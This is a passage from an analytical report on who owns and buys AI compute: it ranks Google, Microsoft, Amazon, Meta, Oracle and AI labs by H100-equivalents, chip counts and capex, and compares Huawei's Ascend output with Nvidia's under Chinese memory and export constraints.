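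Epoch AI divides the group's purchases by combining two analyst estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Epoch AI converts Omdia's chip counts into revenue shares by assuming that the five hyperscalers together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. This gives 18% for Microsoft, 8.4% for Meta, 7.4% for Amazon, 6.3% for Google and 4.7% for Oracle. Epoch AI then averages the two estimates and divides by 0.88, because only about 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres. The resulting shares of data-centre revenue are about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

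There were no new analyst estimates for 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the shares to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending. Microsoft stayed at 21%, Meta rose to about 13%, and Amazon and Google rose to about 9%. Epoch AI gave Oracle 7% to 8%, partly because that was what remained after the others. As a check, it compared Oracle's implied purchases in the first three quarters of 2025 with the company's largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The campus would have taken about half of those chips, which is plausible for a company with other large customers.

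A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest customers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average customer. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.37 million H100e outside China. Microsoft's 21% comes to 498,000 H100e, or about 520,000 when adjusted for the discount. Google's 9% comes to about 223,000 with the same adjustment, and Google also received 796,000 H100e of TPUs that quarter.

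Epoch AI assumes that all US hyperscalers bought Nvidia's chips in the same mix, so its estimates necessarily put Microsoft's Nvidia fleet ahead of Meta's in every unit. If Meta had bought more B200s and Microsoft more H100s, the estimates would not show the difference. Epoch AI's estimates also can't confirm Omdia's order of Nvidia buyers, because they are partly based on it. Bloomberg's figures give that order some independent support, since they rank the same four companies the same way.

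Epoch AI also estimates the holdings of two other large Nvidia customers, CoreWeave and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, reported 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses the company's later growth in power capacity to estimate that it had about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e. For xAI, it counts the chips running at two sites near Memphis, about 340,000 GPUs or 554,000 H100e. CoreWeave ranks above xAI in both units. Both companies' totals cover running hardware, while the hyperscalers' totals include chips not yet installed, so a list of all seven companies slightly understates the relative size of CoreWeave and xAI.

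### The largest owners at the end of 2025

Google was the largest owner of AI compute at the end of 2025, with about 4.98 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI attributes 3.73 million of that to TPUs and 1.23 million to Nvidia chips. Microsoft was second with just under 3.5 million, followed by Amazon with roughly 2.5 million, Meta with 2.31 million and Oracle with just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

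Google's lead comes from its TPUs. If only Nvidia chips were counted, it would rank near the bottom of the four largest owners, as it did in Omdia's tally. According to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis also found that Google probably had more AI compute than any other company. That analysis used much smaller numbers, crediting Google's TPUs with at least 600,000 H100e.

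The figures below roughly convert the same fleets into chips and dollars. For each company's Nvidia compute, they use the averages for Nvidia's shipments outside China up to September 2025, which were 1.38 H100e per chip and about $20,000 per H100e. They assume that AMD supplied a tenth of Microsoft's compute, and they use the MI300X's rating and price for AMD's chips. For in-house chips, they use Epoch AI's counts and prices.

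| Owner, end of 2025 | Chips | H100e | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | over 6.2 million | 4.98 million | about $48 billion |
| Microsoft | about 2.5 million | just under 3.5 million | about $65 billion |
| Amazon | 2.7 to 3.4 million | about 2.5 million | about $35 billion |
| Meta | about 1.7 million | 2.31 million | about $41 billion |

Google ranks first by number of chips and by compute, with 1.4 times as much compute as Microsoft. Microsoft ranks first by cost because it paid nearly twice as much per H100e. Even if Google's Nvidia fleet were at the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.58 million H100e, Google's chips would have cost about $55 billion, still well below Microsoft's total.

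Amazon and Meta also change places. Amazon is probably ahead in H100e and clearly ahead in number of chips, but Meta spent more because it bought almost all of its compute from Nvidia and AMD. The estimate of Amazon's spending leaves out its oldest chips, for which Epoch AI has no price, but these are unlikely to close the gap of about $6 billion. The order in H100e is less certain, because Meta's 90% interval of 1.87 to 2.84 million includes Amazon's estimate and Epoch AI doesn't count Meta's MTIA chips. If Meta's MTIA chips added 200,000 H100e, Meta would be level with Amazon.

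Corrections to the shipment data have affected second place more than first. Without the January 2026 revision to the TPU estimates, Google would have had about 4.0 million H100e, still more than Microsoft. Without the March correction to the Trainium2 count, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million, too close to Microsoft's total to rank the two with confidence.

### Older TPUs and retired chips

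Google's chip count is a poor measure of its compute because its TPUs have improved so quickly. Most of the TPUs it received before 2025 were v5e chips, a small and cheap model meant for running AI systems rather than training them. In 2025 it switched mainly to the v6e, which is rated at almost five times as many operations per second.

| TPUs shipped | Chips | H100e | TDP (megawatts) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
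| Late 2022 to end of 2024 | 3.31 million | 0.94 million | 975 | $11.2 billion |
| January to September 2025 | 2.07 million | 1.86 million | 822 | $8.9 billion |
| Later batch as a share of both | 38% | 67% | 46% | 44% |

In the first nine months of 2025, Google received fewer than two-thirds as many TPUs as in the previous two years or so, but almost exactly twice as much compute, because the average per chip rose from 0.28 to 0.90 H100e. A rival that had bought 2 million H100s by the end of 2024 would have had fewer chips than Google had TPUs, but more than twice as much compute as those TPUs provided. If it had bought nothing more, it would have been behind on both measures by September 2025.

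Epoch AI leaves retired chips in its totals. This is a good approximation for H100e but a poor one for chip counts, because older chips make up a larger share of chips than of compute. If Google had retired every v5e and all its older TPUs by September 2025, its total for TPUs shipped since late 2022 would have fallen by 49% in chips, about 35% in power and 37% in cost, but only 18% in compute.

Nvidia's customers would lose less by retiring their A100s, which made up 12% of the Nvidia chips sold outside China from 2022 to September 2025 and less than 3% of the compute. If Google retired all its v5e and older chips while Microsoft kept every A100, Google would be left with about 4.5 million H100e, a million more than Microsoft. Google would also still have more chips, roughly 3.6 million to Microsoft's 2.5 million.

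Google probably hasn't retired that many. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and Google received most of its v5e chips between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. If every TPU ran for exactly three years, only about 103,000 of the chips in the data would have stopped working by the end of 2025. By the end of 2026 the number would be about 1.1 million, or a fifth of all the TPUs shipped up to September 2025. Those 1.1 million chips provide about as much compute as 206,000 H100s, which fewer than 90,000 TPU v7s could match. A company that replaced its old chips like this would fall in a ranking by number of chips without losing any compute.

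### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in any of these rankings because they rent their chips. Some of Microsoft's 485,000 Hoppers in 2024 were for OpenAI, though heise online notes that it is unclear how many. Epoch AI's estimates of compute by user put OpenAI first at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind a close second, but they start from different records for different companies.

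The estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs start from what their parent companies own. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of Google's 4.98 million H100e, or 3.42 million, was running at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind used about 46% of that, or 1.58 million. The 46% figure averages estimates for two halves of Google's fleet. About half served Google Cloud, according to the company's finance chief. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run its Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half. Much of the rest went to outside cloud customers and to systems that select ads and recommend content.

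DeepMind would match OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e if its share were 51% instead of 46%. Epoch AI's range for that share is 32% to 67%, so DeepMind could easily rank above OpenAI. For Meta, the same calculation starts with 2.31 million H100e, of which an assumed 74% was running, and allocates just over half of the running compute to the AI lab. Adding a small amount of rented compute brings the lab's total to about 1 million H100e.

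Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's spending on rented compute by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and electrical losses, in which case OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e and DeepMind would probably have ranked first.

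The two methods produce different rankings of OpenAI and DeepMind for the end of 2024. OpenAI's estimated total is about 384,000 H100e based on power figures, slightly less than DeepMind's 420,000, but 506,000 based on spending figures, which would put it first. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, but DeepMind's range for that date, 214,000 to 775,000, is so wide that either company could have been ahead.

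The choice of unit makes a larger difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 74% |
| H100e, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Spending on rented compute, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Chips, end of 2025 | about 1.1 million | 1.2 million or more | 110% or more |

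Anthropic's power figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, so it is less reliable than OpenAI's figure for itself. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which implies about 820,000 of those chips. The rest of Anthropic's compute would be about 400,000 chips if they were all Nvidia's, and more if some were TPUs. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia GPUs, which averaged 1.6 H100e each, given its estimated mix of Hoppers and Blackwells. Anthropic may therefore have used more chips than OpenAI, although OpenAI had nearly 50% more compute. The chip counts are too close and too uncertain to show which company used more. Anthropic's low spending may reflect the lower cost of Trainium chips and TPUs, but also rapid growth late in the year, because chips that arrived in the autumn count for less in a yearly total.

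The comparison also depends on whether a lab's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models. Epoch AI counts these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, because only Anthropic pays for them. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Adding the equivalent chips at Microsoft could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to almost 2.2 million H100e, and would make its lead over DeepMind much clearer.

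The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were running worldwide, out of about 20 million sold, and concludes that the five labs probably used less than half. A ranking of labs therefore leaves out most of the hardware that a ranking of owners would include.

Rental deals in 2026 moved some companies in the ranking by use but not in the ranking by ownership. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, which counts for Anthropic by use and for SpaceX by ownership. Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October. Anthropic has also ordered TPUs of its own. The 1 gigawatt planned for 2026 would be about 600,000 TPU v7s, according to Epoch AI, or 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle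 owned at the end of 2025.

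## Rankings from company accounts: spending

Rankings of chip buyers depend on analysts' estimates of purchases, but listed companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter. Amazon spent the most in 2025, at $134.7 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. Microsoft spent $118 billion, Google $91.5 billion and Meta $72.2 billion. Epoch AI uses slightly lower figures for Microsoft and Google, about $110 billion and $90 billion, and puts Oracle at about $35 billion for the four quarters to November 2025.

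Google ranks third by capex, but it owned the most H100e at the end of 2025. Google bought those chips over several years, so a fairer comparison uses only chips bought in 2025. The figures below combine Epoch AI's shipment data for January to September with its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's sales. For AMD's chips, they use Omdia's 2024 shares: about 50% for Meta, 30% for Microsoft and 10% for Oracle. They use the corrected count of Trainium2 chips and leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips.

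| Company | Capex, 2025 | Chip purchases, January to September | H100e bought, January to September | Chip cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $11.9 billion | 1.08 million | $11,100 |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $22.0 billion | 1.43 million | $15,300 |
| Google | $91.5 billion | $17.7 billion | 2.42 million | $7,300 |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $15.1 billion | 1.03 million | $14,600 |
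| Oracle | about $35 billion | $7.8 billion | 0.51 million | $15,400 |

Google bought 1.7 times as much compute as Microsoft, although its capex was 22% lower. Amazon ranks first by capex but third by H100e, and its lead over Meta is too small to be certain.

The compute estimates for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle depend partly on their capex. Epoch AI kept the three companies' Nvidia spending close to a ratio of 3:2:1, in line with their total capex, and then raised Oracle's share somewhat. The three were therefore almost certain to rank in the same order by capex and by compute, so only the figures for Google and Amazon can be used to test whether the two measures agree.

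### Spending plans for 2026

The capex ranking has changed in 2026 because Google now plans to spend more than Microsoft. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) lists the companies' January, July and October plans, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an earlier post in the series, lists their April plans. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

| Planned 2026 capex | January | April | July | October |
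|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which now includes xAI, with up to $88 billion in spending. Not all of that is for AI, since SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites.

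Google's lead over Microsoft looks secure. To meet its plan, Google would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from a record $51.4 billion in the third. But even if it only matched the third quarter, its total for the year would be about $183 billion. Meta's spending would also have to jump, from $34.9 billion to at least $49 billion, but Meta would rank fourth of these four companies even if it didn't.

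In April, Microsoft's spending plan matched the top of Google's range, so a ranking based on the April plans would have put the two companies about level. In the third quarter, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, more than in the second quarter but less than analysts had predicted. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the figure reflected late deliveries of capacity from other companies (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Those late deliveries partly explain the change since April.

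These budgets are a poor guide to compute. If each company got as much compute per dollar of capex in 2026 as it did in 2025, Google would buy more than 2.5 times as much compute as any of the other three. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would be within about 17% of each other, and Amazon would come last despite having the largest budget. New chips will change how much compute each company gets per dollar, so the order of the last three is uncertain.

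### Why Google gets more compute for less money

A company's capex can be converted into compute in two steps:

H100e per dollar of capex = share of capex spent on chips × H100e per dollar spent on chips

Google got about 2.2 times as much compute per dollar of capex as Microsoft, almost entirely because it got about 2.1 times as much compute for each dollar it spent on chips. The share of capex it spent on chips was only about 4% higher than Microsoft's.

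Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin on its TPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of the TPU price covers production and Broadcom's margin, but not Google's design work. Google's chip designers' salaries are mostly counted as research expenses rather than capex. Google's capex therefore excludes some of the cost of a TPU, while Microsoft's includes its share of Nvidia's design costs.

The price difference is large enough to explain the companies' order. Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. If it had paid as much per H100e as Nvidia's customers outside China did, the same compute would have cost about $43 billion, and Google's capex would have been around $122 billion, slightly more than Microsoft's.

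In 2026, Google began buying inventory for TPU sales to other companies. Inventory is not capex, so Google's capex will leave out these chips, although a shipment count attributes them to Google as the designer. Leaving them out is correct for a ranking of owners.

### Warehouses, land and buildings

Amazon pays less per H100e than Microsoft does, but a much smaller share of its capex goes to chips, partly because it also runs a retail business. In 2025, Amazon attributed $96.5 billion of its $142.4 billion in additions to property and equipment to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the other $46 billion went to its retail operations in North America and abroad.

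Counting only AWS puts Microsoft first, AWS second and Google third. But AWS's $96.5 billion includes equipment it has received and not yet paid for, while Amazon's company-wide $134.7 billion does not. Amazon (2026) reports that its unpaid equipment grew by $10.2 billion during the year. If most of that belonged to AWS, then AWS paid for only about $86 billion of equipment, less than Google's $91.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS and Google were again almost level, at $51.1 billion and $51.4 billion, although Amazon as a whole spent $78.7 billion.

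AWS still spent a smaller share of its capex on AI chips than Microsoft did. It also buys ordinary servers for storage, databases and websites, and it may have put up more buildings before their chips arrived. Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Nvidia purchases may also be too low.

No company reports how much of its capex is for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) puts the share at roughly 75% for the five hyperscalers together, but applying the same percentage to each company would leave their ranking unchanged. Google does break down its spending on technical infrastructure by type of asset. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% went on servers and network equipment and the other 35% on data centres. A data centre can last for decades and house several generations of chips, so a company that is building data centres will have high capex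 long before it has a matching amount of compute.

### Leased buildings and rented chips

Companies can also get data centres and chips without buying them, and the accounting varies. Under a finance lease, a company pays for equipment over most of its useful life and records it as its own property. Platformonomics includes these leases in its totals, and they made up $29 billion of Microsoft's $118 billion in 2025. Without them, Microsoft's capex would have been $89 billion, slightly below Google's. Google doesn't use finance leases, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether the leases are counted.

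Meta (2026) reports capex of $72.22 billion, including the principal it repaid on finance leases that year. For Microsoft, Fitzgerald instead counts the full value of newly leased equipment. A company that signs many new leases will look larger under Fitzgerald's method than under Meta's.

Meta's capex excludes most of the cost of some of its largest data centres. Meta owns 20% of the company building its Hyperion site in Louisiana, and other investors own the rest. Hyperion and a similar project in Texas are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and Meta's share is about $8 billion. When Meta starts leasing the buildings in 2028 and 2029, they will add to its capacity, but its payments will be operating expenses.

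Oracle relies even more on leased buildings. S&P Global (2025) notes that Oracle expanded its cloud business without capex as heavy as its rivals', partly by renting space in other companies' data centres. Oracle says the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment, while leases cover land, buildings and power. Its capex was about half of Meta's in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought more than half as much Nvidia hardware as Meta did.

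When a company rents chips, the whole cost of buying them appears in another company's accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have used more compute than most of the companies in the table own, but Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle reported much of the capex for it. The rental company CoreWeave expected to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026. A ranking by capex shows who paid for hardware, so it can't be used to rank AI labs.

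### Newer chips and the year of purchase

A dollar also buys more compute each year. Based on Epoch AI's prices, Nvidia's customers outside China paid an average of about $23,300 per H100e in 2024 and about $16,600 in the first nine months of 2025, after most had moved from the H100 to Blackwell chips. The same budget bought about 40% more compute in 2025, so growth in capex understates growth in compute.

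The timing of spending has little effect on a ranking of the largest companies, because they all increased their spending quickly. Microsoft spent 61% of its combined 2024 and 2025 capex in 2025, and Meta spent 65%. At the prices above, this difference gives Meta only about 1% more compute per dollar than Microsoft. Timing would matter more for a company that bought most of its chips in 2023, or for one that waited until 2025.

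### What $10 billion buys

The table below uses the weights from the first section's table to compare what a fixed budget buys. The middle columns cover bare chips only. The last column estimates how much compute $10 billion buys if the budget also covers servers, networks and buildings.

| Chip | Number of chips | H100e | TDP (megawatts) | H100e with servers and buildings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
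| TPU v6e | 2.46 million | 2.29 million | 936 | 560,000 |
| B200 | 270,000 | 684,000 | 324 | 330,000 |
| H100 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 280 | 210,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 500,000 | 384,000 | 350 | 180,000 |

If chips were the only cost, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much compute in TPU v6e chips as in B200s. But $10 billion of v6e chips would have a combined TDP of 936 megawatts, nearly three times that of the same value of B200s. A buyer would need far more servers, cooling and electrical equipment to run them.

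The last column assumes that these other costs rise with each chip's TDP. Epoch AI puts the price of racks holding B200s, including networking, at under $50,000 per GPU, so everything in the rack other than the chip costs up to $13,000. If buildings cost another $35 for every $65 of equipment, as in Google's accounts, they add about $27,000. The extra $40,000 comes to roughly $33 per watt of TDP, which gives

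full cost per H100e = (chip price + $33 × TDP in watts) ÷ H100e per chip

The v6e comes to about $17,900 per H100e, more than four times the cost of the chip alone, and the B200 to about $30,300. The v6e's advantage over the B200 falls from 3.3 times to 1.7 times, but the order of the four chips stays the same.

The $33 figure is a rough guide, because Google was probably building data centres for future chips, which would make the estimate too high, and construction costs differ between countries. It is much more certain that adding costs that rise with power narrows the cost gap between a cheap chip and an expensive one, unless the cheap chip also needs much less power for the same compute.

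### US and Chinese companies

The largest Chinese companies spend much less than the largest American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Tencent reported capex of 76.8 billion yuan (about $10.7 billion) in 2024. ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't publish comparable accounts, but press reports in December 2025 put its early spending plan for 2026 at about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion). The three figures are for different years and cover different things, but they add up to about $50 billion a year, less than Meta alone spent in 2025.

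The difference in compute is larger, because Chinese companies get less for their money. The H20s and Ascends shipped in the first nine months of 2025 cost $17.6 billion, almost exactly what Google spent on chips. Google got 2.42 million H100e for that amount, while the Chinese buyers together got 476,000. They paid about $37,000 per H100e, five times as much as Google and more than twice as much as Microsoft.

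Export limits are the main reason for the high average. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the B200, which costs about $14,600 per H100e, so many bought the H20, which costs about $80,000 per H100e. At that price, $10 billion buys only 125,000 H100e.

Huawei's prices are harder to judge. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) compared the 910B, at about $16,000, with Nvidia's H100, at its original retail price of $44,000. At those prices, the two chips delivered the same number of 16-bit operations per dollar. At the $25,000 that Epoch AI now uses, the H100 delivers about 1.7 times as many per dollar as the 910B. The price of a Huawei chip may also be lower than its full cost. Blablová and Rahman report that less than half of what Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, produces yields working chips, and that SMIC needs state support to cover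 the losses. That support is a cost to China, but it doesn't appear in Alibaba's or Tencent's capex.

Export limits also affect how much Chinese companies can spend. The April 2025 restrictions froze their H20 orders, so a low figure for that year may reflect a lack of chips rather than a lack of money. Some of the compute they use appears in other companies' accounts. ByteDance, for example, rents chips from Oracle, and the capex for those chips counts as American. Smuggling could raise China's total considerably. Epoch AI estimates that it brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to the mainland in 2024 and 2025.

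### How far spending can be trusted

Spending has advantages as a unit. Auditors check companies' annual accounts, and quarterly results come out within weeks, while estimates of chip shipments can change by almost half, as they did for Amazon's Trainium2. Spending also covers every type of chip. Epoch AI's H100e totals leave out Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia, but the companies' capex includes the money they spent on them.

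These advantages are smaller in practice. Amazon labels the cash-flow figures in its quarterly results "unaudited", and auditors do not verify spending plans. Analysts also disagree about totals from published accounts. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $359 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025, while Fitzgerald's total is $416 billion. Microsoft's and Amazon's finance leases, about $32 billion together, could explain only a little over half of this $57 billion gap.

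Capex works best for comparing companies that buy similar chips. Epoch AI estimated from capex alone that Microsoft accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 11%. Its final figures, which also draw on other evidence, are 21% and 13%, so the order is the same and the ratio is almost unchanged. Microsoft spent 63% more than Meta in 2025, and Meta got only about 18% more compute per dollar of capex, so Microsoft is also clearly ahead in compute.

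Microsoft's capex in 2025 was 1.3 times Google's, but it would have needed to be 2.2 times Google's for Microsoft to match Google's purchases of compute. Even perfectly accurate capex figures couldn't have shown which company was adding more compute.

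## Rankings from Chinese chip production

Export limits have pushed Chinese buyers towards chips designed in China, especially Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. In H100e, that is 0.88 million for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Nvidia leads in both units, by about 4-fold in chips and 26-fold in compute.

### From a quarter of the chips to 4% of the compute

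Nvidia's lead in compute is its lead in chips multiplied by the difference between the two companies' average chips:

26 = 3.9 (ratio of chip counts) × 6.6 (ratio of average H100e per chip)

Nvidia's average chip in 2026 counts for about 3.9 H100e, because the company mostly ships the B300 and the first chips of its faster Rubin generation. Huawei's average is 0.59. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which have the same processor but different memory.

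| Huawei's 2026 output | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, cheaper type | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | foreign, smuggled | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |

The 910C's weight is still the least certain. Epoch AI calculates it here by dividing the chip's 16-bit rating by the H100's. Halving the weight would lower Huawei's total to 0.71 million H100e, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

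Whether Huawei is catching up also depends on the unit. In the first nine months of 2025, it shipped 18% as many chips as Nvidia and 6.6% as much compute. In the 2026 forecast, it ships 25% as many chips but 3.8% as much compute. Between the two periods, Nvidia's average chip more than doubles in H100e, while Huawei's becomes slightly weaker because the 950 has a lower rating than the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's two pieces of processor silicon smaller so that more of them would be made without defects.

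### How the memory shortage shapes the count

Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips packaged beside the processor. Without it, Huawei can't finish HBM-based chips, however many processors it has. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) named HBM as the bottleneck. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. That is far below the 805,000 in the SemiAnalysis projection that Epoch AI used. Much of the disagreement about Huawei's output is about how much foreign memory it had.

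Epoch AI's forecast for the 910C shows how it gets from memory to chips. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Huawei then used about 7.6 million of them for 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each, after losing a fifth in packaging. The rest is enough for

(10.4 million − 7.6 million) ÷ 8 × 80% = 280,000 chips

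Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Without smuggled memory, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to 1.27 million chips, or about 0.72 million H100e.

The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage by using memory that is easier to make, probably from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. This chip accounts for half of Huawei's chips, so the total would be much lower if Huawei had used only HBM. But the 950PR reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, and the two chips count equally in H100e.

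The count also depends on how much memory Huawei puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes each, and that there is enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 of them. The same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips with 144 gigabytes each. Even 240,000 chips would equal only 4% of Nvidia's output by number and about 0.5% by H100e.

Epoch AI expects the output that Chinese HBM can support to reach about 1% of Nvidia's compute by 2028. It splits the gap into two factors, the ratio of usable HBM and the ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM:

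- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production grows quickly in this forecast, which removes most of the first factor. The second factor more than triples because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. More memory would therefore raise Huawei's chip count much more than its share of compute.

### How far the forecasts agree

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei has at most 6% of Nvidia's compute. If Rubin were delayed and every Nvidia chip in 2026 were a B300, Nvidia's total would be 14.9 million H100e and Huawei's share would be similar, at 5.9%. With its present mix of chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia.

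McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025. The analysis includes a case meant to be generous to Huawei, with output well above most public estimates. The chip ratios below follow from its assumptions.

| McGuire's high case | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei as a share of Nvidia, chips | Huawei as a share of Nvidia, compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
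| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Huawei's share of chips more than doubles in two years, while its share of compute falls by more than half. In McGuire's median case, there are half as many Huawei chips, and Huawei's compute falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027.

McGuire's high case of 800,000 chips now looks about right for 2025, since Epoch AI estimates the same number. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases. McGuire was therefore probably too cautious about Huawei's volume, but the conclusion about compute hardly changes. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, because both use 4.5 million Nvidia chips for 2025 and take the chips' ratings from the companies' published plans.

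### The case that Huawei is closer

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the best-known argument that Huawei is now a serious rival. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, he calls Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants" and says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. He has also said that the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, but part of the argument is sound. Epoch AI agrees that the controls push Chinese AI developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the developers' experience with these chips could help Huawei improve its software.

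Huang cites Huawei's share of sales within China, while McGuire cites total compute worldwide. Huawei can win much of the Chinese market and still fall further behind Nvidia in total compute, because Nvidia's sales elsewhere are growing so fast.

Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in performance, while Epoch AI rates the 950 at half an H100. The difference may come from the number format used. The 950 can do 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, almost exactly the H100's 8-bit rating. If each chip were rated in its fastest format, the 950 would be worth 1.01 H100e and Huawei's 2026 total would rise to 1.42 million H100e. But a B300 would then be worth 6.8 H100e. If all of Nvidia's chips were B300s or better, its total would be at least 40 million H100e and Huawei's share would be no more than about 3.5%.

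Huawei does somewhat better by memory bandwidth. Its 2026 chips have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes per second, nearly 6% of the Nvidia total implied by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, may offer the same bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, at an assumed $40,000. Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by linking far more of them into a single system than Nvidia does, but this doesn't increase the total number of chips.

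Huawei is also far behind Nvidia by revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would bring in about $236 billion at $40,000 each, so Huawei's revenue would be about 5% of Nvidia's. Huawei's $12 billion divided by its 1.5 million chips is $8,000 per chip, much less than Epoch AI's estimates of $15,000 to $20,000. The revenue figure may leave out chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres, or the 950PR may be much cheaper than the other models. If Huawei's prices had been that low in 2025, it would have ranked well behind Google by cost that year instead of second.

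### Nvidia and Huawei inside China

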